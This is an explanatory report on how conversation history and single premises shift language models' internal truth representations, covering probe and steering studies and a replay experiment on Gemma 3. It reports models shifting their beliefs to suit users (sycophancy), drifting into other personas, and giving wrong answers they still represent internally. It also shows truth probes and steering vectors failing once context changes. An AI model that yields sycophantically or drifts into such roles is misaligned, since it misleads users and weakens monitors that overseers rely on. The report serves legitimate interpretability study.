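# How small changes in conversation history shift a language model's internal beliefs

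## What an internal belief is and how its sensitivity is measured

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model's context is all the text it has available when it produces the next word, which can include the operator's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, pasted documents, and results from other programs.

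Since the answer depends on all of that text, a small change in the text can change the answer. A user who asks for the capital of Australia and adds "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" may get a different reply from one who only asks. Researchers call such a change to the text a perturbation. They want to know whether it altered the model's estimate of what is true or only the reply, and whether the effect was reasonable. A new laboratory result should change the model's estimate of the hypothesis under test, but "are you sure?" contains almost no information about the capital of Australia.

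In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) suggest looking for a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and then uses the tag to work out what to output. They leave open whether any model has such a mechanism. "Belief" below has only this sense and does not imply that the model is conscious or sincere.

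### How a model reads its context

The program cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

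Within a layer, units called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "New Orleans is in", for example, the vector for "in" picks up information from "New" and "Orleans". A small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to that token's vector, which then passes to the next layer. This running vector is called the residual stream, and the numbers in it are the model's activations. The model computes the next token from the last token's vector after the final layer, so any context that affects the next token has to reach that vector.

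Information in this design flows only forward. A remark in the fifth turn of a conversation cannot change the vectors for the second turn, only what the model computes from the remark onward. To see how the remark affects the model's belief in a claim, an experimenter has to present the claim again after the remark. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it, and each new conversation starts from the same state, so if a belief shifts during a conversation, the added text caused the shift.

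Researchers can read the residual stream and also write to it. The usual reading instrument is a probe, a small classifier separate from the model. The experimenter feeds in a few hundred or a few thousand statements with known truth values, saves the activations over the last token of each, and trains the probe to tell the true ones from the false. A linear probe computes

p(true) = σ(w · h), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

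where h is the activation vector, with the average over the dataset subtracted, and w is the set of weights that the probe learns. It never sees the text. The vector w points along a direction in activation space, and if true statements lie towards one end of it and false ones towards the other, researchers call it a truth direction.

Writing to a model's activations is called steering. The experimenter adds a vector to the activations partway through the computation and observes how the output changes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces one common approach to inference-time intervention, a 2023 method that trains a probe on every attention head, picks the heads whose probes score best, and shifts their activations along the difference between the two classes' average activations.

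### What a model says, what it does and what a probe reads

The simplest way to learn what a model believes is to ask it. Its stated belief may be a word, a percentage, or the probability it gives to "yes" against "no". A second way is to observe its behaviour, such as which bet it places or which option it picks when something depends on the claim. A third is to probe the model, which gives what this report calls the internal estimate. The three often disagree in language models, though we would expect them to roughly agree in a person who is honest and paying attention.

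*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared asking with probing on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using three sets of questions. Probing was more accurate in all six comparisons. For GPT-J, the margin was under one percentage point on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions from web searches, and more than 20 points on CREAK, a set of true and false assertions. Earlier writers had likened this pattern to lying, reasoning that the model "knows" the right answer but outputs another.

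If that account were right, the probe should often be confidently right when the model's answer is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by confidence and found a significant number of such cases only in CREAK, along with many where the probe was wrong instead. Otherwise, the disagreements were mostly on questions where either the probe or the answer was uncertain. Much of the probe's advantage came from calibration: when it gave a probability of 70%, it was closer than the model to being right 70% of the time. A weighted average of probe and answer did better than the probe alone in four of the six comparisons, which would be odd if the probe simply had access to what the model "really" thought. The comparison also favoured the probe because it had trained on labelled examples and the model had not. When the team trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of questions, its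 answers did better than the probe's on two of the three sets.

Later work found larger gaps. *Inside-Out* (2025) scored candidate answers to factual questions using the model's internal computations and its visible token probabilities, and reported that the internal scores showed 40% more knowledge on average, in relative terms. How much of such a gap only a probe can find is a separate question. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model 1,200 logic problems, each with a proposed conclusion. Half were valid and half had been made invalid by a single edit. The model answered YES to every one, but a probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid cases with an AUC of 0.96 (AUC is the chance that a random valid case scores above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing).

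The model's output probabilities already contained most of this apparently hidden knowledge. The gap between its scores for YES and NO tended to be wider when the conclusion was valid, and ranked the cases with an AUC of 0.89. The model still always answered YES because its YES score was higher in every case. Moving the threshold, a correction with one parameter, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model of the same family about thirteen times the size, the probe's lead over the output scores shrank to 0.008. A one-word answer is therefore a crude measure of even the stated belief, and comparisons with an internal estimate should use the probabilities behind the answer.

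A model's actions can be inconsistent with both its internal and its stated beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three open models on games with hidden information, such as a repeated two-choice game in which the model had to infer an opponent's fixed strategy from past rounds. Probes recovered the hidden facts better than the models' verbal guesses in four of five comparisons, though the internal estimates relied too heavily on the first and latest observations. The models played poorly given either set of beliefs, and acting optimally on what the probe decoded would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. A perturbation could therefore shift the internal estimate without changing the action, and an experiment that records only one of the three measures would miss this.

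### How researchers find a truth direction

Much of this literature has used or disputed the method that Marks and Tegmark introduced in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They built sets of short statements that were uncontroversially true or false ("The city of Denver is in Vietnam", "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four") and ran them through LLaMA-2 models.

Marks and Tegmark first had to find where to look for the truth value of a statement. They took a prompt in which the model must judge the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and made a true version by replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto". Then they copied activations from the true version into the run on the false one, one position and layer at a time, and recorded how far the model's answer shifted towards TRUE. Three groups of activations mattered. The group over the city's name presumably represented the city, and the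 group at the end of the prompt the model's upcoming answer. Marks and Tegmark looked for the truth value in the group between them, over the last word of the statement and its full stop.

To get the direction they averaged the activations of the true statements, averaged those of the false ones, and subtracted:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false).

The difference of means requires no optimisation. It also avoids a problem with ordinary logistic regression, which can give a direction that is tilted away from the truth direction to reduce interference from an overlapping feature.

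θ seems to pick out truth rather than a quirk of sentences about cities, since probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models. The probes could also be detecting how probable the text was. Negated statements help test this, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but ends in a probable word. On negated vocabulary statements, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89 in the largest model. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such datasets.

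In the steering test, Marks and Tegmark checked whether the model uses the direction θ by adding it to the activations of false statements and subtracting it from those of true ones. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels a false statement TRUE as confidently as it does a real truth. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction derived from statements about cities and their negations was tested on statements about Spanish vocabulary. It scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. The logistic-regression direction from the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified about equally well. A probe's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether the model relies on what the probe reads.

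The direction derived from likely and unlikely text still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same steering test, even though it is useless as a truth classifier on many datasets. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability are closely correlated in the vocabulary statements they steered on. That is plausible, but it also means that successful steering does not by itself show that a direction represents truth.

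### Truth, or something that travels with it

Levinstein and Herrmann had raised the general objection before the LLaMA-2 experiments. They examined probes that earlier researchers had trained on true and false sentences, none of which contained a negation. The probes scored over 80% on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some negated examples, so the probes had not learned to detect truth.

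More varied training data would fix that particular failure, but a probe still has to be trained on sentences whose truth value nobody disputes. In such sentences, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would score just as well. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple statements cannot be used to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

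A probe could seriously mislead studies of context if it tracks something like agreement with the preceding text instead of belief. A document that repeats a falsehood ten times would then change the probe's output a lot, and an observer would report a change of belief when the probe had only picked up the repetition.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, assigning opposite truth values to a sentence and its negation and the same value to a sentence and its paraphrase. It should be uniform across subjects. Finally, the model should use it, which can be tested by altering the representation and checking whether the outputs change to match. No single requirement is sufficient. A probe that meets all four is much less likely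 to be detecting something other than belief, though it still could be.

The evidence since then is mixed. Poulis and colleagues probed every layer and found that the problem with negation occurs in the early layers. In layers 4 to 10 of their main model, a probe trained on plain statements about cities got the negated versions almost perfectly backwards, but by the middle layers the same kind of probe handled both. Part of the original failure may therefore have come from the choice of layer. But a probe trained on counting among two cities reached an AUC of only 0.57 when there were five to count, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city task. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also gave a truth direction almost at right angles to the one found without it.

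In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, and found that probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. The same probes scored about 0.55, close to guessing, on cases where a model had changed its answer to suit a user's stated view. A probe trained on all the domains together did well everywhere, so a general direction exists. However, the model may not rely on it, because steering along directions specific to one domain raised confidence in correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly lowered performance.

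If a probe was trained on encyclopaedia facts and its reading doesn't change during a conversation with a pushy user, the model's belief may have stayed the same, or the probe may fail to detect changes in that setting. The sensible remedy is to validate the probe on the kind of conversation being studied.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds a check that takes little effort. Before crediting a model with a representation, a researcher computes how well the input text alone predicts the label, and counts only what the probe gains above that floor. Garg rechecked four well-known probing studies, one of them about truth, and found that some of their claims hold up while the input text largely explains others.

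### How far a belief moved, and how far it should have

In the basic experiment, researchers ask a model the same question with and without the perturbation in its context, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. The most common summary is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes. It works on any model, including those whose internals outsiders can't access, but it doesn't measure how much the model's probabilities change. If the probability of YES falls from 0.95 to 0.55, that doesn't count as a flip, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does. The model that answered YES 1,200 times could shift substantially on every problem and still have a flip rate of zero.

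A finer measure is the shift in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. For a yes-no question, it is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. For a linear probe, it is w · h, so the perturbation's effect is w · (h_after − h_before), which measures how far the activations moved along the truth direction. The size of this shift depends on how the experimenter fitted the probe. Marks and Tegmark scaled their steering vectors by the distance between the average activations for false and true statements, and that distance could also be used as the unit here.

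Log-odds have a further merit, which is that Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + ln [ P(remark | claim true) / P(remark | claim false) ].

The last term, the log of the likelihood ratio, is the full shift that the new text justifies. For example, take a model that gives a claim a probability of 0.90 and then reads a remark that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, so the odds should fall from 9:1 to 3:1, which is a probability of 0.75. Suppose the model's probability drops to 0.30 instead.

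| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remark | 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| Warranted afterwards | 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| Observed afterwards | 0.30 | 3 to 7 | −0.85 |

The model's log-odds moved by 3.04, when the remark warranted a move of 1.10. This means the model treated the remark as 21 times as likely if the claim is false than if it is true, when the correct ratio was three. A model that stayed at 0.90 would also have been wrong, because it would have ignored evidence. A remark that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a log ratio of zero and warrants no movement. Such a remark is called a cue, and any systematic shift it causes is an error.

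Outside a textbook, someone has to supply the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. One solution is to build an artificial world in which they are known. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models on invented protein classes and experiments, and found that they generally break Bayes' rule when they update in context. Recent models came close to the correct answer when they could reason step by step and run code. This is encouraging for laboratory data with a stated likelihood, but it helps less with evidence such as a user's frown, for which nobody has specified the probabilities.

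The alternative is to take the likelihoods from the model itself. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured the probability a model assigned to each piece of evidence under rival hypotheses, then compared the update this implied with the one that occurred. All their models updated too little. The models they tabulated shifted by between 0.30 and 0.48 for each unit of log-odds implied by the evidence. The result may not carry over to chat assistants, because these models had at most about 14 billion parameters and had been trained only to continue text. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a model that updated too much. Its test gave a model with a strong prior belief 25 facts in favour of a hypothesis and 25 against. The model's estimate fell to 0.51, about what it would be with no prior belief, whereas an explicit Bayesian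 calculation gave 0.74.

When the new text is somebody's opinion, the likelihood ratio is hard to determine even in principle, because a user's opinion is some evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for their prior and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome does and does not occur, then computed the posterior those answers imply. This tests only coherence, and a model that treated every user as infallible could pass. They therefore added a control in which the same opinion appears once as the user's own and once as an unnamed third party's. If the model's belief shifts more for the user, the difference may be sycophancy. It is not quite proof, since users sometimes know more than strangers about the subject, but nothing in the prompt shows that this user does.

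Atwell and colleagues used stated probabilities, and Imran and colleagues used the probabilities of the models' output text. Holding an internal estimate to the same standard requires a calibrated probe, meaning that nine in ten of the statements it scores at 0.9 are true. The probe must also stay calibrated once the perturbation is in the context, which is harder to achieve because the truth direction can move when the context changes.

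## One sentence placed before a claim

The smallest perturbation in this literature is a single sentence placed before the claim. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, first posted in 2024, use this pair as their example:

- Premise: "December is during the winter for New York."
- Hypothesis: "In New York, days are shortest in December."

A reader who accepts the premise has a reason to accept the hypothesis, but loses that reason on learning that the premise is incorrect. An unrelated sentence, such as one about tree bark, should make no difference.

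In the prompts, the pair comes from a school science question. The model first reads the question (when does New York have its shortest period of daylight, December or June?), then one or more premises of the form 'The statement "…" is correct', and finally a line calling one of the two answers correct. Changing "correct" to "incorrect" negates a premise. Schouten and colleagues preferred this to inserting "not", because "four children are not playing in some water" still suggests that there are four children.

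The science questions come from the EntailmentBank dataset, and a model may have already learned the answers in training. A second dataset, SNLI, consists of descriptions of pictures that the model isn't given, so the model should depend on the premise to judge the hypothesis. For example, the premise might be that four children are playing in some water, and the hypothesis that the children are wet. The models were Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a text predictor follow requests. All are small and old by current standards.

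Schouten and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on the activations at the full stop after the hypothesis. Two of them, difference of means and logistic regression, use labels that mark which sentences are true. The other two are trained without labels. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction along which a sentence and its negation get probabilities that sum to one, and the team's own variant looks for a plane in which the activations of the two versions mirror each other. The team trained every probe twice, once on hypotheses alone and once on hypotheses that followed an affirmed premise.

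### What should happen to the reading

Write p(h) for the probe's reading of the hypothesis alone and p(h; q+) for its reading after an affirmed premise. The premise effect is

PE = p(h; q+) − p(h),

and its average absolute size is the probe's premise sensitivity. If a probe read only what the model had learned in training, this would be zero.

Two error scores measure how much the reading changes after a premise that should have no effect. One uses a string of random letters as the premise, and the other uses an unrelated sentence. Each score is the absolute change in the reading divided by the size of the premise effect. Zero is ideal, and a score of one means the irrelevant text moved the reading as much as the relevant premise did.

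Negated premises are harder to score because two responses are defensible. If the model accepts the label in the text, then marking "December is during the winter for New York" as incorrect should lower its belief in the hypothesis, or at least not raise it. Schouten and colleagues call this a conditional belief. If the model instead relies on what it learned in training about when winter is, the label should not matter, which they call a marginal belief. They score departures from each pattern separately and don't expect a model to satisfy both.

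### Relevant premises work, and so does gibberish

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the science questions, at the layer where each probe was most accurate. The middle columns show average probabilities that the hypothesis is true.

| Probe and its training text | Layer | Entailed, premise affirmed | Entailed, premise negated | Contradicted, premise negated | Contradicted, premise affirmed | Error, random letters | Error, unrelated sentence |
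|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, hypothesis only | 16 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Difference of means, hypothesis only | 19 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression, with premise | 18 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means, with premise | 14 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Relevant premises shifted the probe readings in the right direction. Changing "correct" to "incorrect" lowered the scores of entailed hypotheses and raised those of contradicted ones, even for probes trained without premises. This is a cleaner test than comparing scores with and without a premise, because the entailed hypothesis is also the right answer to the exam question, and a model may rate it highly even without the premise.

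On these questions, the models mostly treated the preceding text as true. For probes trained with premises, the error score was between 0.04 and 0.08 against the conditional pattern and about 1.2 against the marginal one. Results for the picture descriptions were less clear. A logistic-regression probe trained on bare hypotheses gave entailed descriptions an average of 0.67 after an affirmed premise and 0.75 after a negated one. This looks wrong, because a claim that children are wet should score higher after a statement that they are playing in water than after a denial of it. Shared vocabulary could produce this result. Schouten and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned quirks of SNLI's wording, which reveal some of the labels without any premise.

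The dependence on the premise develops in the middle layers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers, a difference-of-means probe trained on bare hypotheses gave entailed hypotheses a score of 0.55 at layer 9, whether the premise was affirmed or negated. By layer 20, the score was 0.72 with the premise affirmed and 0.57 with it negated. In the smaller Llama, the team found no layer where a probe both classified hypotheses better than chance and ignored the premise, so these models do not seem to keep a separate, context-free estimate. Instruction tuning made OLMo's later layers respond much more to whether a premise was labelled correct, as one would expect after training that rewards a model for accepting what users tell it.

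The last two columns of the table show a problem. For the first probe, random-letter premises such as "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk" moved the reading as much as real premises did. The larger model had larger errors. Its logistic-regression probe, trained on bare hypotheses, had errors of 1.80 for random letters and 1.45 for unrelated sentences. Training with premises reduced the errors to roughly half the premise effect in both models.

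Some of these errors may be less serious than they look. The scores use absolute changes, so inconsistent shifts in both directions count as much as consistent shifts in one. The "unrelated" science sentences were also distractors that the dataset's makers had ranked as potentially relevant. For a question about visibility in fog, one reads "Clouds / dusts block visible light", which might reasonably change a careful reader's belief a little. But relevance can't explain the effect of random letters, or of the unrelated sentences in the picture-description data, which describe a different picture. On the picture descriptions, the premise-trained probes still had errors of about 0.5 to 0.65 at their most accurate layers.

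Schouten and colleagues conclude that the models showed only limited coherence, and that current truth probes do not justify attributing beliefs to them. The limited coherence could come from the probes or from the models. Using several kinds of probe makes it less likely that a flaw in one method explains the result, but all of them are designed to find a single direction, so they could share a weakness.

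### Why an irrelevant sentence might matter to a text predictor

Part of this behaviour looks reasonable if false statements cluster in natural text, as Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. In a corpus of annotated news articles, about 2% of the events with a definite label had not happened, but two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore predict the next words better if it assigns a higher probability to falsehoods once one has appeared.

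They showed that this incentive is enough to create a truth direction by training a tiny model on pairs of invented facts, where either both facts were right or both were random. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. After around 7,500, it began to separate true from false pairs along a line in its activations, and its confidence in the memorised answer dropped when the first fact was wrong.

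A real model behaved similarly. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete sentences about which language a person speaks. Putting two false sentences before the prompt, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of 4.55. Adding the truth direction to the activations at layer 11 tended to raise that probability.

So a sentence can be irrelevant to a claim and still be informative about the document. If a text already contains two errors, it is less likely to state the speaker's language correctly, though the facts about the speaker haven't changed. A probe for beliefs may mix the model's estimate of whether the claim is true with its estimate of whether the text will be accurate. The same idea might extend to Schouten's random letters, since a text that labels gibberish "correct" is unreliable, but Ravfogel and colleagues did not test that.

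### Moving the premise without changing the text

The word "correct" could also affect how the model represents the premise and the hypothesis separately, without the model using the premise to evaluate the hypothesis. Schouten and colleagues tested for this by editing activations in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They left the text unchanged, so the premise about December was still labelled "correct". In layers 8 to 14, they shifted the activations over that label and the full stop after it towards "false" along the truth direction, by the distance between the average true and average false statement. Then they measured the hypothesis along the same direction.

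After the edit, entailed hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable, by at most about ten percentage points. Changing the word itself to "incorrect" lowered the difference-of-means reading for entailed hypotheses from 0.86 to 0.58 in this model, so the edit reproduced roughly a third of the effect of the real negation. The rest of the effect may come through parts of the computation that the edit did not change, such as the activations over the premise's own words.

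This is good evidence that a premise's position along the direction partly causes the hypothesis's position. Logistic regression, usually the most accurate probe in these experiments, gave the direction with the weakest effect, much as in Marks and Tegmark's steering tests. The experiment measured the outcome with a probe, not with the model's answers, so it does not establish that the shift changes the model's output. A direction that represented "this text presents the sentence as correct" rather than truth would pass the same test. Pushing the premise the same distance along a random direction would have been a useful control, since all three directions in the comparison came from truth probes.

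### How context turns and stretches the truth vector

These experiments hold the probe's direction fixed and ask where a claim lands on it. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, ask what context does to the direction. For each claim, they instructed the model to support it in one prompt and to reject it in another, and saved the activations just before the answer. Subtracting the activations for the false answer from those for the true one gives a truth vector v for that claim. They then repeated the procedure with a passage of context and compared the two vectors:

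cos θ = (v_context · v_alone) / (|v_context| |v_alone|), relative magnitude = |v_context|² / |v_alone|².

The angle θ measures how far the context turned the vector, and the relative magnitude measures how much it stretched or shrank it.

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. The four datasets, split into eight sets, covered fact-checked claims with evidence, films with plot synopses, corporate lobbying, and general questions with a passage that either agreed with or contradicted what a model had learned in training.

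In the early layers, the vectors with and without context were nearly at right angles. The angle then shrank, though never to zero, and reached its minimum near layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller ones. After the minimum it usually stayed flat, but in every model except SmolLM it grew again when the passage contradicted the model's knowledge, and also for political fact-checks. Changes in length were less consistent. In Llama's final layer, the relative magnitude reached 1.34 for passages that agreed with prior knowledge, which means the vector was about 16% longer. In Mistral it fell to 0.85 for political claims.

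To test whether the passage's content mattered, Adarsh and colleagues replaced it with five kinds of irrelevant text: random letters, random words, grammatical nonsense, random Wikipedia paragraphs, and passages belonging to other claims. With eight sets of claims, this gives 40 comparisons per model. The table counts those in which the relevant passage had a significantly larger effect in the final layer than the irrelevant text, before correction for the number of tests.

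| Model | Turned the vector more | Lengthened the vector more |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 7 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

Judging by the counts, magnitude responds to relevance in all four models, but the angle responds reliably only in the larger two. This differs slightly from Adarsh and colleagues' summary, which is that relevance affects direction in larger models and magnitude in smaller ones. They suggest that small models have too few dimensions to spare for separate directions. That may be right, but the four models come from four different families, so we can't separate the effect of size from that of their other differences.

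Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge had the clearest effect. In Llama, they turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did. With the lobbying texts, which are very hard to read, irrelevant passages often turned the vector further than relevant ones did.

The lengths of a claim's two vectors and the angle between them measure how context alters the contrast between supporting and rejecting the claim, whichever is correct. Swapping the claim's true and false labels would reverse both vectors but leave the angle and lengths unchanged, so it would be a mistake to read these angles as changes of belief. Steering along averaged truth vectors flipped nearly all the answers in three of the models, so the contrast does affect the output. But the angles correlated only weakly with changes in the probabilities the models gave to "True" and "False".

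When a premise turns the vector by an angle θ, a probe trained on bare claims captures only the part of the new vector that lies along the old direction. That part is cos θ of the new vector's length, or half at 60 degrees. This may be one reason Schouten's probes made smaller errors after training with premises.

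## Whole conversations replayed to a model

If context turns a truth vector by more than 90 degrees, a probe trained without that context rates false answers above true ones. In January 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported that some conversations have this effect on Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model. For most of these conversations, the team pasted in a finished script, formatted as though Gemma had written the assistant's lines, and then tested how the model represented the answers to various questions.

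### The margin score

All the questions had yes-or-no answers, with equal numbers of each, so a probe could not succeed by detecting the word "yes". Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", were unrelated to the conversation. The team also wrote topic questions for each conversation. For a conversation about consciousness, one was "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience).

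They presented every question twice, once with the assistant answering "Yes" and once with "No", and saved the activations over the answer. This showed how the model represented both answers, including any that it would not have given itself. The probe was a logistic regression, which the team trained to tell factual from non-factual answers on 90% of the generic questions, keeping the rest for testing. They summarised its readings in a margin score:

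margin = Σ [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ],

where the sum runs over the questions q in a set, a⁺ is the factual answer, a⁻ is the other answer, and φ is the probe's reading in log-odds. For example, if "No" scores 2 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −1, that question adds 3 to the margin.

The subtraction cancels anything that shifts both answers equally. This mattered in the conversation about consciousness, which somewhat lowered the probe's factuality scores for all the answers. The size of the margin is hard to interpret because it grows with the number of questions and depends on how the team fitted the probe, but the sign is informative. A margin of zero would mean the probe no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, as we would expect if the model had lost the information. A large negative margin means the model still separates them, but the wrong answers are now on the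 side the probe labels factual.

### Opposite day

The simplest script has three exchanges. The user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The assistant agrees, also in opposites, and then answers two easy questions wrong, saying that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun.

The margin on unseen science questions was clearly positive without the script, fell sharply after the announcement, and became negative over the next two exchanges. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed too. The share of general factual questions that Gemma answered correctly fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The team found the same reversals in Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer, though the results were noisier.

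Gemma's belief about the size of the sun probably did not change. The team suggests that the probe may have learned which answer the model is supposed to give. Developers train models to answer factually, so in ordinary chats the expected answer is also the factual one, and the original training questions could not distinguish the two. The team therefore retrained the probe on questions with and without the opposite-day script, always labelled according to the real facts, and used this version in the main experiments.

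This fix removes only one confound, as does adding negated sentences to a probe's training data. The new direction could still track agreement with the preceding text instead of truth.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The first of the longer scripts was part of a published conversation in which a different model discusses its own consciousness. In the second, an assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras, which are energy centres of the body in some Indian traditions, and eventually calls itself a god. The team included the second script partly because the right answers about consciousness are more open to dispute than those about chakras.

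In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. The retrained probe gave a similar result to the original. The reversal appeared in the first layers where the probe worked reliably, about a third of the way through the model, and persisted in later layers.

The answers that Gemma gave changed along with the probe readings. The table shows the percentage that were correct in each context.

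| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

Gemma got every chakra question wrong after the chakra script. Guessing would have gotten about half of them right, so Gemma must still have represented the right answers in some form. The change also spread a little beyond the topic. Accuracy on questions such as "Are you a large language model?", which the team counts as generic, fell by 27 points after the script in which the assistant calls itself a god. The set of consciousness questions was probably small, since its three percentages match 19, 10 and 8 correct answers out of 22.

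To check whether the result was an artifact of replaying another model's words, the team held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. They repeated the user's messages, with small changes where Gemma's replies required them. The margin for the topic questions became negative again.

An assistant's praise of chakras is poor evidence that they exist, so it wouldn't justify a large shift in the model's estimate, even though the praise helps predict what the same assistant will say next.

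### Changing sides, owning up and telling stories

The team then wrote a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious, and had Gemma process both sides as its own lines. After a few turns, the readings for the consciousness questions began to swing back and forth depending on which side had just spoken.

A single exchange could also undo part of an earlier shift. At the end of the chakra script, the team added a message in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and asks the assistant to review anything problematic. In the scripted reply, the assistant criticises its earlier answers. This exchange moved the chakra readings substantially back towards the facts, but the margin stayed negative. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly shrank, though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The team tentatively suggests that the self-criticism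 made the model less confident in general.

Scripts in which the user asks for a story and the assistant writes one had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the readings. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, with the same name as the model being tested, changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did.

### Model size, another probe and steering

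Among the smaller versions of Gemma 3, the 12-billion-parameter model showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change on the topic questions. The smallest model may just be worse at following a long conversation, so its result does not necessarily mean that its beliefs are steadier. The results suggest that the effect will not disappear as models grow, although three sizes of one model family are limited evidence for a trend.

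The team also tried contrast-consistent search, one of the label-free methods from the premise experiments, but it did not find a more stable direction. They trained 100 probes with it and kept the 70 that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly when no conversation came first. After a long conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance even on the generic questions. On the topic questions, the probes usually did no better than chance, and often worse.

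Steering was also unreliable. The team used activations from just before the answer to find the direction that best predicted whether the answer would be "Yes". Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" when there was no conversation. After the chakra script, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "No" to the chakra questions, though the consciousness script produced no such reversal. A steering vector validated on short prompts, or even on one long conversation, could therefore have the opposite effect in another conversation.

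### A character or a changed belief

The DeepMind team thinks Gemma's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and resists describing this as a change of belief. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a general version of this account in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their view, a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A conversation might then shift the model towards a different character.

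Some evidence suggests that such drift occurs in ordinary use. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked Qwen 3 32B along a direction in its activations that separates the Assistant from other personas. It did this across 100 conversations in each of four areas, with GPT-5 playing the user. The model stayed close to the Assistant when it helped with code or writing. It drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions of AI, the category that includes the consciousness script.

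Other researchers describe a conversation's effect on a model as a change of belief, particularly when they study the model's stated opinions. Bayesian accounts treat the context as evidence that the model updates on. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) applies this idea to a model's own earlier answer, treating that answer as evidence for the next one.

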